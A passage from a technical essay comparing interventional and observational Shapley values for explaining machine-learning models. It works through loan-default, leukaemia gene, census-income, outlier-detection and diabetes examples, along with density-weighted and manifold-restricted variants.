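| 0.8 between $x_2$ and $x_3$ | 1 | 2.4 | 2.6 |
| 0.8 between every pair | 1.84 | 2.00 | 2.16 |
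| −0.8 between $x_2$ and $x_3$ | 1 | 1.6 | 3.4 |

The positive correlations in the table spread the credit between features, as Chen, Janizek and colleagues found, but the negative one moves the Shapley values further apart. With the negative correlation, if we know only that $x_2=1$, the expected value of $x_3$ is −0.8 and the expected output is $2-2.4=-0.4$, so $x_2$ makes a negative contribution when it is added first.

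Observational values are also much slower to compute, since they require a conditional mean for each of the $2^d$ coalitions. Chen, Janizek and colleagues found a shortcut for linear models. The observational values are then linear in $x$, so the slow sum over coalitions can be done once and stored in two matrices that are the same for every person. Once these matrices are known, or estimated from a sample of coalitions, each explanation takes only a few matrix multiplications.

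### Changing a loan application

For the applicant's case, Chen, Janizek and colleagues trained a logistic regression on records from LendingClub, a peer-to-peer lending site, to predict default from features such as age, the amount requested and the number of open bank accounts. Logistic regression is linear in the log odds, the logarithm of the ratio of the probability of default to the probability of no default, so the formulas above apply.

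They ranked each applicant's features by Shapley value and set the top ten to their means, one at a time in ranked order, measuring the predicted log odds of default after each change. The log odds fell far more when they followed the interventional ranking than when they followed the observational one.

This result was almost inevitable, because setting feature $i$ to its mean lowers the log odds by exactly $\beta_i(x_i-\mu_i)$, which is its interventional value. After $k$ changes, the total drop is the sum of $k$ such values, so changing the features with the largest interventional values first lowers the log odds at least as much as any other order.

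Suppose the log odds are $3x_2+x_3$, the applicant is at $(1,1,1)$, and the means and variances are as before. The model doesn't use $x_1$, which has a correlation of 0.8 with $x_2$. The interventional values are $(0,3,1)$ and the observational values are $(1.2,1.8,1)$. Changing the two features with the largest interventional values, $x_2$ and then $x_3$, lowers the log odds by 4. The two largest observational values belong to $x_2$ and $x_1$, and changing those features lowers the log odds by only 3, because changing $x_1$ has no effect.

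Chen, Janizek and colleagues give much the same explanation for their result, so the experiment illustrates their argument more than it tests it. A different measure might well have favoured observational values. I'd expect them to have done better if the experiment had measured how well an outsider could forecast the bank's score from a few facts about the applicant, because they are built from such forecasts.

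A ranking that does well on this test isn't necessarily good advice either, because applicants can't set some features, such as age, to the average. Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020), in *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*, add that people can't tell from a Shapley value which way to change a feature. In their one-feature model, $f(x)=2-(x-1)^2$, $x$ has mean 0 and variance 1. The average output is 0, so a person with $x=1$ gets a score of 2 and a Shapley value of 2. That person might conclude that a higher $x$ would raise the score further, but 2 is the maximum.

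A Shapley value can also differ from the effect of resetting a feature, because it averages over many coalitions. In the model $4x_1+2x_1x_2$ with baseline $(0,0)$, feature 1 has a Shapley value of 5 at the input $(1,1)$, but setting it to 0 lowers the prediction by 6. The LendingClub test works so well because it uses a linear model, where the two numbers are equal.

*Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues, 2026) reports a related test on several risk datasets, using logistic regression and boosted trees. The test removed features in order of importance and measured how quickly the model became uncertain. Interventional and observational values got the same average score, 0.16, so the advantage in the loan experiment doesn't appear in every deletion test.

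They also tested the explanations on 37 people, including professional fraud analysts, who completed 3,735 case reviews with either no explanation or one of eight Shapley variants. No variant reliably improved their accuracy. Observational explanations multiplied the odds of a higher confidence rating by 1.58. Interventional ones multiplied them by 1.11, which was too small to distinguish from no effect. Scores on the deletion test didn't predict how clear people found an explanation or how confident it made them. The participants were judging other people's cases, so the study doesn't show what would help an applicant, but it is a good reason not to treat a deletion score as a measure of usefulness.

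### Finding the genes behind a drug response

For the biologist's case, Chen, Janizek and colleagues used real measurements of gene expression, or how active each gene is, in patients with acute myeloid leukaemia, a blood cancer. Nobody knows all the genes that determine a real drug response, so the researchers simulated one by adding up the expression levels of 40 genes, picked at random from 1,000, plus Gaussian noise. The data kept the real correlations between genes, and the researchers knew which genes determined the response.

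They fitted a Lasso model, a linear regression that penalises the sum of the coefficients' absolute values and so sets many coefficients to zero. They then ranked the genes by the average size of their Shapley values across many patients, once with interventional values and once with observational values, and counted the true genes up to each position in each list. A random list would contain four true genes in its first hundred. Both rankings did better than random, and the observational one found more true genes than the interventional one.

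The Lasso tends to keep one gene from a correlated group and drop the others. Suppose gene A affects the response, but the Lasso drops it and keeps a correlated gene B. The interventional value of A is then zero for every patient, the same as for every other gene the model dropped. If A and B have a correlation of 0.8 and B has a coefficient of 1, a patient with standardised expression 1 for both genes gets observational values of 0.4 for A and 0.6 for B. The observational values therefore rank A above dropped genes that are uncorrelated with any gene the model kept.

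Unlike the loan experiment, this one could have favoured either method. If the Lasso had correctly kept A, the same rule would have given 0.4 to B, which has no effect on the response. Observational values help only when they recover more from the Lasso's omissions than they lose through such false credit. Whether they do depends on the correlations, the noise and the strength of the penalty. The simulated response was also an equally weighted sum of measured genes, which suits a linear model, whereas a real response may involve interactions and unmeasured causes.

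The phrase "true to the data" is slightly too strong here, because observational values still average the fitted model's outputs. If the Lasso drops a causal gene and every feature correlated with it, the causal gene gets no credit under either method.

Chen, Janizek and colleagues then asked whether changing the model could have the same effect. The Elastic Net adds a penalty on the squares of the coefficients to the Lasso penalty. Suppose two genes are always identical and their coefficients must sum to 1. The Lasso penalty is the same for $(1,0)$ and $(\tfrac12,\tfrac12)$, but the sum of squares falls from 1 to $\tfrac12$, so the Elastic Net splits the weight equally between the genes. Interventional values recovered more true genes from an Elastic Net than from a Lasso, an improvement similar to that from using observational values with the Lasso.

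Estimating the matrices for the observational values took six hours on a 2018 MacBook Pro, while tuning and fitting the Elastic Net took seconds. This weakens the case for observational values even in the experiment where they performed better. Much of the trouble came from the Lasso, which a biologist who is free to choose the model can replace, unlike an auditor who has to explain someone else's model.

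A method can also find more of the true genes without finding the right set. *MinShap* (2026) gives the example of a chain in which $X_1$ affects $X_2$, $X_2$ affects $X_3$, and only $X_3$ affects the outcome directly. Let $X_1$ have variance 1, and let each later variable equal the one before it plus independent noise of variance 1. Once $X_3$ is known, the other two add no information about the outcome, but they still get credit. If $v(S)$ is the variance of the outcome that the features in $S$ explain, the Shapley values of $X_1$, $X_2$ and $X_3$ are 1/3, 5/6 and 11/6. The smallest sufficient set is $X_3$ alone, but ranking the features by Shapley value doesn't show how many to keep.

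Someone looking for a root cause would want $X_1$ instead. van de Wiel, Goedhart and colleagues (2026) face this problem in *How important are the genes to explain the outcome*, with 845 colorectal cancer patients whose genes may affect relapse partly through the stage of the tumour. They use observational values, citing Chen, Janizek and colleagues' finding that interventional values approximate them poorly in sparse models. They also use asymmetric Shapley values, adding genes before disease stage. In one of their simulations, genes are half as important as disease stage when all orders count, and twice as important when genes must be added before stage. An explanation meant to find root causes therefore depends on which orders are allowed as well as on the choice of expectation.

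### Kumar's catch-22

Earlier in 2020, Kumar and colleagues called the choice between the two expectations a "catch-22", because each has serious faults as a measure of importance.

Observational values require a model of how all the features depend on one another. They also change with the list of features, as in the $y^2$ example. Kumar and colleagues add an exact copy of a feature. In the linear example with $\rho=0.8$, the observational values of $x_2$ and $x_3$ are 2.4 and 2.6. Adding a copy of $x_3$ to the list lowers the value of $x_2$ to 1.73 and gives $x_3$ and its copy 1.63 each, or 3.27 in total, although the predictions are unchanged. If one copy were a protected characteristic and the other a seemingly harmless proxy, two fairness audits of the same model could report different numbers just because one audit listed both features.

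Interventional values avoid this if the model ignores the copy, but they depend on the model's behaviour on spliced inputs. For example, if a third feature is defined as the product of the first two, splicing will produce rows in which it isn't.

Some of Kumar and colleagues' objections apply to both the interventional and observational expectations. For example, if $f=x_1x_2$ and the features are independent with mean zero, both methods split the prediction equally between the features. For the input $(10,\,0.1)$, each feature therefore gets 0.5, even though the first value is 100 times the second. They conclude that the Shapley framework is ill-suited as a general method for measuring feature importance.

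Chen, Janizek and colleagues reply that having two approaches is not a critical flaw, because each is meaningful "when applied in the proper context". I think this answers one part of the critique, since two quantities can differ without either being wrong, and we can choose between them by stating the explanation's purpose. But the bank's explanation still relies on spliced inputs, and the biologist still has to estimate how a thousand genes vary together. The experiments also provide little evidence about interactions, since both models are linear. Chen, Janizek and colleagues acknowledge that limit and suggest rewriting models in terms of independent underlying factors, for which the two expectations would agree.

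### How later work states the choice

SHAP's documentation adopted the phrases "true to the model" and "true to the data" for two options in its explainer for linear models. Researchers share this wording but still disagree about which approach is the default. In February 2026, *Statistical Inference and Learning for Shapley Additive Explanations (SHAP)* described the interventional perspective as dominant in recent work, while *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models*, from the same month, said the observational formulation had "become standard".

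Some papers still treat one choice as better in general. *InstaSHAP* (2025) uses observational values on the grounds that the alternatives overemphasise the model's algebraic structure at the expense of statistical structure. The loan applicant, however, is asking about the algebraic structure. Gnasso (2026), in *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance*, is closer to Chen, Janizek and colleagues. He calls the choice "not a settled matter" and says that the two formulations target different estimands, or quantities to be estimated. He prefers the observational one for finding which features carry information about the prediction, and develops confidence intervals for an overall importance score based on it. In a simulation with five features and 500 cases, his 95% intervals contained the true score between 91% and 96% of the time. Such intervals would be useful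 for a gene ranking, though a thousand genes are much harder to handle than five features.

For some tasks, the choice seems to matter very little. In *Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions*, Mougan Navarro (2025) trained classifiers to tell which of two ethnic groups a person belonged to from the Shapley values of a model's predictions. On four US census tasks, switching between the two expectations barely changed the classifiers' performance. For income, the score was 0.736 either way, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The models and classifiers were linear, and both kinds of Shapley value are then linear transformations of the same features, so a classifier can often extract the same information from either. One person's explanation could still differ between the two expectations.

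According to Sarpong and Commey's July 2026 taxonomy, interventional values describe how the prediction would change if someone forced a feature to its baseline value, and observational values describe how the expected prediction changes once someone observes the feature. The first description is exact for a linear model, but when features interact it covers only one of the marginal contributions that the Shapley value averages. Sarpong and Commey also list claims that no standard attribution supports without strong further assumptions, including that raising a feature by one unit would change the prediction by its Shapley value, and that one feature matters more than another for the underlying phenomenon. A biologist who ranks genes for further study wants to make the second claim. The leukaemia simulation satisfied the necessary assumptions by construction, but in a real study the biologist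 has to defend them.

For tabular data, Sarpong and Commey recommend using interventional values by default and also discussing observational values where correlations are structural, as when one column is a function of another. They write that a study that reports "the Shapley value" without naming the value function has reported "an underdetermined quantity". Their ten-item checklist therefore includes the baseline or reference distribution, the value function and the known failure modes.

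They fill it in for a credit-risk model with 14 features, using interventional values and 1,000 reference rows from the training data. Under failure modes, they report a correlation of 0.71 between income and debt-to-income ratio, and warn that interventional values "underattribute" the joint effect of the two. They would need to state what target these values fall short of. In the linear example above, $x_2$ and $x_3$ together get 5 under both expectations, and only the split between them changes.

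## An income model and an outlier detector on inputs that never occur

An interventional expectation depends on the model's output for spliced inputs. When features depend on one another, many splices are off-distribution, meaning they never or almost never occur in the data. *Please Stop Permuting Features* (Hooker and Mentch, 2019) gives the example of a model that takes both gender and pregnancy status as inputs. Shuffling pregnancy status among the rows makes the model score pregnant men as often as pregnant women. *RelShap* (Lee, Fonseca and Stoyanovich, 2026) describes a rejected loan applicant who is 35 and whose recorded life stage is "middle". If an explanation keeps this applicant's age and takes everything else from a 63-year-old, the model scores a 35-year-old whose life stage is "older".

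Shapley values can be undefined when the function being explained has no output for some inputs. *A Computationally Feasible Framework for Causal Probabilistic Explanation* gives a small credit example in which the features are gender, credit and whether a check failed. Nobody can have credit coded 1 together with a failed check, and the function has no value for that combination. If credit and the check are both absent and each is drawn separately, the impossible combination gets a weight of one quarter, so the Shapley values of both applicants, Alice and Bob, are undefined. Drawing the two features together from real rows would fix this for Alice, whose check didn't fail, but not for Bob, whose check did. Keeping his failed check and taking credit from another row produces the impossible combination half the time.

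*A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (2025) raises the same difficulty for policies, which map the state of an environment to an action. Combining parts of two states may not produce a valid state. Most models return a number for any input, but when the state is invalid, it isn't clear what the policy's output, or a change in it, means.

### Extrapolation

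Training adjusts a model to reduce its error on rows that occur. Two models that differ only on inputs that never occur have the same training and test error, so good test results are no evidence about a model's outputs on those inputs.

Hooker and Mentch studied the consequences for permutation importance, which is the rise in a model's error after someone shuffles one column. Shuffling a column also splices rows. They simulated ten features between 0 and 1 and an outcome that was a weighted sum of them plus a little noise. The first five features had coefficient 1, and the other five had 0, 0.5, 0.8, 1.2 and 1.5. When the features were independent, random forests, neural networks and linear models all ranked them in the right order. When the first two had a correlation of 0.9, linear models still got the order right, but forests and networks ranked those two above the other three with coefficient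 1, and often above the feature with coefficient 1.2.

A second simulation shows why forests go wrong. The outcome depends only on $x_1$, but $x_1$ and $x_2$ are so strongly correlated that the data lie along a diagonal. A decision tree cuts the space of inputs into rectangles and predicts the average outcome of the training rows in each, and a random forest averages many trees. The corner where $x_1$ is high and $x_2$ is low has no data, so a rectangle that covers it has to extend to rows elsewhere. In some trees it reaches rows where both features are high, and in others rows where both are low. The forest's prediction in the corner therefore mixes the outcomes of both groups, and it changes with $x_2$ even though the outcome doesn't. Neural networks fail differently. When Hooker and Mentch trained 100 of them on such data, predictions varied much more between networks as the inputs moved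 away from the diagonal.

The size of the problem depends heavily on the model. Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues (2026), in *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations*, fitted three models to the Boston Housing data, which has 506 rows and 13 features. The most accurate on test data was a linear regression with a product term for every pair of features. For one house with a predicted value of 6.0, the SHAP value of the property-tax rate was 448. The regression predicted values near −1,000 for some of the spliced inputs used to compute that SHAP value. For the other two models, a random forest and a neural network, Borgonovo and colleagues report that extrapolation had little effect overall. A forest can't predict −1,000 because it averages outcomes from the training data, whereas a product of two features can grow without limit.

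*Unrestricted Permutation forces Extrapolation* (Hooker, Mentch and Zhou, 2019), a later version of Hooker and Mentch's paper, draws a distinction like the one between the loan applicant and the biologist: a score may summarise a fixed model or estimate how the outcome depends on the features. Extrapolation biases the estimate but doesn't bias the summary in that sense, because the model does return those numbers. The summary may, however, cover behaviour that nobody will see. A bank that explains its own model can therefore defend interventional values as accurate, but it should still explain why the model's output for a 35-year-old in the wrong life stage matters to the applicant.

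### Two income models

Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues (2020), in *Shapley Explainability on the Data Manifold*, argue that a model's behaviour away from the data is partly arbitrary. Suppose that $d$ hidden factors determine $n$ features, apart from a little noise, and that $d<n$. The features then satisfy $n-d$ constraints of the form

$$\Psi_k(x_1,\dots,x_n)=0.$$

Real inputs lie on the surface that these equations define, which Frye and colleagues call the data manifold. Since $\Psi_k$ is zero for every real case, adding it to any of the model's inputs changes the function without changing any prediction that anyone will observe.

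Weight, height and BMI satisfy $\text{BMI}=\text{weight}/\text{height}^2$. Suppose one model returns the BMI input and another calculates weight divided by height squared without using that input. The two models give the same output for every person. Interventional values nevertheless give BMI all the credit in the first model and none in the second, because combining one person's BMI with another person's height and weight breaks the equation, so the models' outputs differ. Observational values are the same for both models.

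The same step can remove a sensitive feature. If the other features determine a person's sex, one can solve the constraint for sex and substitute the result into the model. The new function doesn't take sex as an input but gives the same output as before for every real person.

Frye and colleagues tried an approximate version on 1994 US census data covering 49,000 people and 13 features. They trained a neural network to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year, and it was right 85% of the time. They trained it further with a penalty for changing its output when only sex changed. The retrained network had the same test accuracy and made the same prediction as the original for 98.5% of the data. Its interventional value for sex, averaged over the data, was zero. The observational values, which they estimated with a learned model of the conditional distributions, were similar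 for the two networks. Slack and colleagues showed in 2020 that people can exploit such gaps to mislead an audit.

The experiment is a little less decisive than the algebra. The other features in the census data don't determine sex exactly, and the two networks differ on whether income exceeds $50,000 in 1.5% of cases, or roughly 700 people. Their agreement on the rest doesn't prove that the second network reconstructs sex from other features. If sex had affected few of the first network's decisions, removing its influence would also have left most predictions unchanged. The interventional value of zero for sex correctly describes the second network's use of that input but, as with the lender's deleted ethnicity column, it doesn't show that the network treats men and women alike.

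### An outlier detector

For outlier detection, Frye and colleagues built a test with a known right explanation. They generated 10,000 points with 20 features each. In 99% of the points, all 20 features were noisy copies of one hidden value, either 0 or 1. In the remaining 1%, the first five features were copies of the opposite value. They fitted an isolation forest, a detector that cuts the data at random and flags the points that take few cuts to isolate. It classified every point correctly.

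A point in the 1% is an outlier because its first five features disagree with the rest, so Frye and colleagues counted an explanation as wrong unless those five had the largest Shapley values. They computed both expectations from the known distributions, which rules out estimation error in the conditionals. About a quarter of the interventional explanations were wrong when there was hardly any noise, and two thirds were wrong when the noise had a standard deviation of 0.15. The observational explanations were wrong far less often at every noise level.

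The splices cause these errors. For example, an outlier might have its first five features near 1 and its other fifteen near 0. Adding feature 6 to the empty coalition copies a 0 into each background row. About half of those rows consist of ones, so they become nineteen ones and a zero, which is unlike any ordinary point. Feature 6 is then credited with an anomaly that the splice created. Under the observational expectation, a value near 0 for feature 6 makes the absent features very likely to be near 0 too, which gives an ordinary point.

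The forest's behaviour seems reasonable here, although Frye and colleagues present it as uncontrolled. A row of nineteen ones and a zero is an outlier, and a perfect detector would flag it. A model that extrapolated better would therefore not fix the explanation.

A more familiar failure occurs with images. Frye and colleagues trained a network that recognised handwritten digits with 98% test accuracy. The interventional method removes pixels by replacing them with pixels from other digits, and the resulting patchwork doesn't look like a digit. Almost all the credit came from large coalitions, where few pixels were missing and the network could still recognise something. The interventional explanations were faint and scattered, while the observational ones clearly showed the digit's strokes.

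### Negative importance and retrained models

Frye and colleagues also averaged explanations over whole datasets. They computed each feature's Shapley value for the probability that the model gave to a case's true label, then averaged these values over all cases. The resulting global values sum to the accuracy of labels drawn at random from the model's predicted probabilities, minus the accuracy that the class balance alone would give. If each global value is to be read as its feature's share of the accuracy, none should be negative when every feature carries useful information.

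One of their examples involves the severity of a disease, the intensity of treatment, and death as the outcome. For a numerical version, suppose severity $s$ and treatment $t$ are each 0 or 1 with equal probability and agree in 90% of patients. The probability of death is $0.2+0.6s-0.1t$, and the model returns exactly this probability.

| Global value | Severity | Treatment | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
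| Interventional | 0.156 | −0.019 | 0.137 |
| Observational | 0.100 | 0.037 | 0.137 |

Treated patients die more often because they are sicker, but the model's treatment term lowers the predicted risk. On its own, that term moves the prediction away from the true label on average, so treatment gets a negative interventional value. Its observational value is positive because knowing whether a patient was treated still helps to predict death. The model is right for all four combinations of $s$ and $t$, so bad extrapolation doesn't cause the negative value. The negative value is a reason not to read interventional values as shares of accuracy, which is a narrower objection than the one about outputs that training doesn't control.

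The same thing happened with real data on abalone, a kind of sea snail. A network used eight features, including four weights and three lengths, to predict whether an animal was older than the median. It was right for 78% of the test cases. The weights and lengths are tightly correlated. One feature had a large negative interventional value, while the observational values were all positive.

There is a theoretical reason to read observational values as measures of predictive information. If the model returns the true probability of each label $y$, then

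$$v(S)=\sum_z p(z\mid x_S)\,p(y\mid x_S,z)=p(y\mid x_S),$$

where $z$ runs over the possible values of the absent features. This is what the best possible model would return if it had only the features in $S$.

Frye and colleagues checked the claim on survey data about drug use. They trained a random forest to predict whether people had ever taken LSD from ten yes-or-no answers about other drugs. With so few possible answers, they could estimate the observational expectation by drawing real people who matched on the known features. They then trained a separate forest for each of the 1,024 subsets of the ten features and used each forest's accuracy as the value of its subset. The resulting Shapley values agreed with the observational values of the original forest. One forest and the observational expectation could therefore replace 1,024 forests for someone who wants to know which answers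 help to predict LSD use. The test can't show which answers the original forest relies on, because each retrained forest can use whichever answers remain in its subset.

### When the difference between two models matters

Two models that give the same outputs on all current data may give different outputs later. Suppose a clinic uses the model that takes BMI as an input, and a software update starts recording BMI as 0 for every new patient. The clinic's model fails at once, while the model that divides weight by height squared is unaffected. Before the update, the two models had identical observational values, so only the interventional values could have shown the clinic that its model depended on the BMI field.

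The old data never contained a person of normal weight and height with a BMI of 0, so such inputs were off-distribution until they became common. An engineer who expects the data to change has good reason to check how the model handles them. But an interventional explanation is a haphazard way to check, since the inputs it splices together from the old data may not resemble those that will occur after the change.

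The observational expectation also gives credit to features the model never uses. *A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* plays down this objection because models learned from data tend to use every available feature to some degree. That makes such cases rare, but correlation can still shift credit between two features that a model uses.

### Weighting outputs by density

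Yeh, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Threading the Needle of On and Off-Manifold Value Functions for Shapley Explanations*, keep the splices but give less weight to improbable ones. Their joint baseline value function is

$$v(S)=f(x_S,x'_{\bar S})\,p(x_S,x'_{\bar S}),$$

where $x'$ is a fixed baseline and $p$ is the probability or density of the spliced input. A second version averages over many baselines.

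In the running example, $f=4x_1+2x_1x_2$, and the inputs $(1,1)$ and $(0,0)$ each have probability 0.4 while the other two each have probability 0.1. With input $(1,1)$ and baseline $(0,0)$, the coalition $\{1\}$ produces the rare input $(1,0)$, where $f$ is 4, so its value is $4\cdot0.1=0.4$. The full coalition has value $6\cdot0.4=2.4$, and the remaining two coalitions have value 0. The Shapley values are 1.4 and 1.0, compared with 5 and 1 for the ordinary baseline method.

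Yeh and colleagues derive their formula from seven axioms for the value function, which Shapley's axioms take as given. Four of them restate linearity, symmetry, the dummy condition and efficiency for the model and the density together. A fifth requires that $v(\emptyset)$ depend only on the model and density at the baseline, and a sixth that $v(S)$ depend only on inputs that match the explained case on $S$. The seventh, robustness, requires that if two models satisfy $|f_1(x)-f_2(x)|\,p(x)\le\epsilon$ for every $x$, their value functions differ by at most $T\epsilon$, for some constant $T$. Two models can therefore differ a lot where the density is low and still have similar value functions. Only the joint baseline value function satisfies all seven.

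No method that sets $v(N)=f(x)$, as ordinary Shapley explanations do, can satisfy the robustness axiom, including the observational one. The axiom lets $f$ change at the explained input by $\epsilon/p(x)$, which exceeds any fixed multiple of $\epsilon$ if that input is rare enough. Joint baseline values satisfy the axiom by giving up efficiency in the usual sense. They sum to $f(x)p(x)-f(x')p(x')$, which is 2.4 in the example, where the prediction is 6.

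The values therefore explain the product $f\cdot p$, and a low output and a low density look the same in a product. Taufiq, Blöbaum and Minorics (2023), in *Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values*, give a striking counterexample. Let $x_1$ and $x_2$ be independent standard normal features and let $f=\exp(x_1^2/2)$. Then

$$f(x)\,p(x)=e^{x_1^2/2}\cdot\frac{1}{2\pi}e^{-(x_1^2+x_2^2)/2}=\frac{1}{2\pi}e^{-x_2^2/2}.$$

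The density cancels $x_1$ completely, so the unused feature gets all the attribution and the only feature the model uses gets zero. Because the features are independent here, both standard expectations would have given the right answer without correction.

Yeh and colleagues tested robustness with an income model that was biased by sex and an altered version that made the same prediction on over 99% of test cases. The share of credit for sex turned negative under the baseline and interventional methods, and two estimates of the observational value fell by more than half. The joint baseline value fell only slightly. The drop in the observational estimates is consistent with Frye and colleagues, because exact observational values are immune only to changes at inputs with zero probability. Changes at rare inputs can still alter the exact values, and estimation adds further error.

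The method also requires fairly little computation. Its density estimate comes from a classifier trained to distinguish real inputs from artificial noise. For images from 50 classes, training this classifier took 74 seconds, compared with 2,976 seconds for the extra model behind the observational values. Yeh and colleagues then deleted the highest-ranked pixels and measured the area under the curve of the remaining $f\cdot p$ or model output, where lower is better. Each method did better on the quantity it explains. On $f\cdot p$, joint baseline values scored 0.207 and ordinary baseline values 0.27, while on the model's output alone they scored 0.549 and 0.504.

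### Discarding improbable splices

Taufiq and colleagues proposed a different compromise, ManifoldShap. Choose a region $\mathcal Z$ where the model's behaviour matters, make splices in the usual way, throw out those that fall outside $\mathcal Z$, and average the model's output over the rest:

$$v(S)=\frac{\mathbb E\bigl[f(x_S,X_{\bar S})\,\mathbf 1\{(x_S,X_{\bar S})\in\mathcal Z\}\bigr]}{\mathbb P\bigl((x_S,X_{\bar S})\in\mathcal Z\bigr)}.$$

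The symbol $\mathbf 1$ equals 1 when the condition in braces holds and 0 otherwise. This form assumes, as Janzing and colleagues do, that an intervention changes only the number typed into the model. The region could contain all inputs whose density exceeds some threshold, or it could be the smallest set that holds, say, 99.9% of the probability. In practice, a classifier can decide whether a splice looks real.

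In the running example, let $\mathcal Z$ contain only the two common inputs, $(0,0)$ and $(1,1)$. When $x_1=1$ is known, the only splice in $\mathcal Z$ is $(1,1)$, so $v(\{1\})=6$, and $v(\{2\})=6$ for the same reason. The average output over $\mathcal Z$ is $v(\emptyset)=3$.

| Value function | $\phi_1$ | $\phi_2$ | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline $(0,0)$ | 5 | 1 | 6 |
| Interventional | 2.6 | 0.6 | 3.2 |
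| Observational | 2.0 | 1.2 | 3.2 |
| Joint baseline | 1.4 | 1.0 | 2.4 |
| Manifold-restricted | 1.5 | 1.5 | 3 |

The restricted values are further from the interventional values than the observational values are, because such a narrow region leaves almost no room to change one feature without the other. In Janzing's example, where the model returns $x_1$ and the two features are always equal, restricting the splices to inputs that occur gives each feature 1/4 for the input $(1,1)$. These are the observational values, so the dummy feature $x_2$ again receives credit. As the region grows to include every splice, the values become interventional. Choosing the region is therefore largely a choice between observational and interventional values, which the method was meant to avoid.

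The next table compares what the two compromises keep of the usual properties, stated for the model rather than for $v$.

| Property | Joint baseline | Manifold-restricted |
|---|---|---|
| Linearity in the model | Kept | Kept |
| Values sum to | $f(x)p(x)-f(x')p(x')$ | $f(x)-\mathbb E[f(X)\mid X\in\mathcal Z]$ |
| Unread feature gets zero | If the density ignores the feature too | If $\mathcal Z$ is a box that covers the feature's whole range |
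| Interchangeable features get equal values | If density, input and baseline are symmetric too | If density, input and $\mathcal Z$ are symmetric too |
| Changes to the model have limited effect | If they are small after weighting by density | If they are small inside $\mathcal Z$ |

A box here is a region that limits each feature separately, such as ages from 18 to 80 and incomes from $0 to $200,000. A box that contains all the data also contains every splice, so the restriction excludes none of them. A region that excludes unrealistic splices has to follow the correlations between features, and then the guarantee for unread features no longer applies.

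The robustness guarantee follows because, if two models differ by at most $\delta$ inside $\mathcal Z$, averages of their outputs over $\mathcal Z$ also differ by at most $\delta$. Taufiq and colleagues also prove that, among methods that average the model's output over some distribution and are robust in this way, theirs uses a distribution as close as possible to the interventional one.

Taufiq and colleagues tested manifold-restricted Shapley values on two normally distributed features with a correlation of 0.85 and a model that returns $x_1$. For 500 inputs, they counted how often $x_2$ wrongly got the larger Shapley value in absolute size. This never happened with interventional values. It happened for 4% of inputs with manifold-restricted values, about 20% with joint baseline values averaged over many baselines, and more than 30% with observational values. The linear formula in Rozenfeld's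 critique predicts 32% for the observational method, so the exact values have this problem even without estimation error. Taufiq and colleagues then changed the model only outside a region estimated to hold 99.9% of the probability. After this change, $x_2$ got the larger value for more than half the inputs with the interventional method, but for only about 10% with the manifold-restricted method.

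The test treats the interventional values of the unaltered model as the truth, so the interventional method was bound to do best in the first round. The second round is more informative because it shows how much an explanation can change when the model's behaviour on nearly all real cases stays the same. Taufiq and colleagues acknowledge that their method approximates interventional values less well when the data fill only a thin part of the space, which is also when splicing does the most harm.

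### Rules from the database

RelShap, a 2026 method by Lee and colleagues, excludes impossible inputs with explicit rules instead of an estimated density. The rules come from the structure of the database and from patterns in the data. In the loan example, each age belongs to exactly one life stage, so fixing the age at 35 forces the life stage to be "middle", and the other features still come from a background applicant. The ordinary interventional value of life stage was 0.2299, the largest of any feature. Under RelShap it was exactly zero, and age had the largest value. Both calculations used every coalition and every background row, so sampling error can't explain the change.

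The interventional value was exact and nonzero, so the model does respond to life stage. RelShap gives life stage no credit in this case because age already determines it, although Lee and colleagues note that the value needn't be zero in general. An applicant might accept the zero, since nobody can change life stage without changing age, but it would mislead an engineer checking which columns the program uses.

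Rules can also be too strict. In one mode, RelShap traces rows back to the original database tables. Only one applicant is 35, so fixing the age also fixes employment and total transactions, and age alone yields the full prediction. The rare row in Sundararajan and Najmi's $y^2$ example had the same effect on observational values.

Lee and colleagues report that, in controlled tests with a known dominant feature, RelShap identified that feature while Kernel SHAP, ManifoldShap and an observational method did not. There is still no evidence about whether such corrections help the people who read explanations. Oliveira e Silva and colleagues left manifold methods out of their study with fraud analysts because these methods often need generative models or assumptions unsuited to systems that must respond within milliseconds.

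## Diabetes patients: estimating the observational expectation from data

The small examples so far came with a known feature distribution, but a real dataset contains only rows. Sundararajan and Najmi used the records of 442 diabetes patients to show what can go wrong when someone treats the empirical distribution of the rows as the true distribution.

The records give each patient's age, sex, BMI, average blood pressure and six blood serum measurements, labelled s1 to s6. The outcome is a score for how far the disease had progressed a year later. Sundararajan and Najmi trained a Lasso on three quarters of the patients. It explained 35% of the variance, and its coefficients were 399 for BMI, 291 for s5, 4.9 for blood pressure and zero for the other seven features. All the features have the same scale, so blood pressure has little effect on the model's predictions.

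### Matching patients

The most direct estimate of $v(S)$ comes from the patients who share the explained patient's known values:

$$v(S)\approx\frac{1}{|T_S|}\sum_{t\in T_S}f(x^{t}),\qquad T_S=\{t: x^t_S=x_S\}.$$

The Shapley calculation puts the features in a random order and starts with all the patients. It removes those who differ from the explained patient on the first feature, then those who differ on the second, and so on. Each feature's contribution is the change in the remaining patients' average prediction when that feature is used to remove patients.

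This works when many rows share the same values, as in the survey of ten yes-or-no answers about drug use. But a blood measurement with several decimals may appear in only one row. If all ten of a patient's values are unique, any one of them identifies the patient, as in the $y^2$ example, so each feature gets a tenth of the difference between the prediction and the average. If the prediction is 50 points above average, each feature gets 5 points, including the seven that the model doesn't use.

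Some values in the real data do repeat, since sex has only two. Across 20 patients, Sundararajan and Najmi found that the Shapley values of BMI varied more than those of sex. Such a difference can come from how finely each feature is recorded, as well as from the model. Suppose a patient's other nine values are unique, and patients of the same sex average 2 points above the overall mean. Sex then adds 2 points in the one ordering in ten where it comes first and nothing otherwise, so its Shapley value is 0.2. The other nine features get 5.53 each, whether or not the model uses them. When Sundararajan and Najmi added a tiny amount of noise to the data, all ten features got identical Shapley values.

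They also tried smoothing, which counts a patient as a match if each known value is within a set limit of the explained patient's. They tried limits of 0.1 and 0.2 standard deviations. The Shapley values changed with the limit, noticeably for s2, which the model ignores, and they found no clear way to decide how much smoothing to use.

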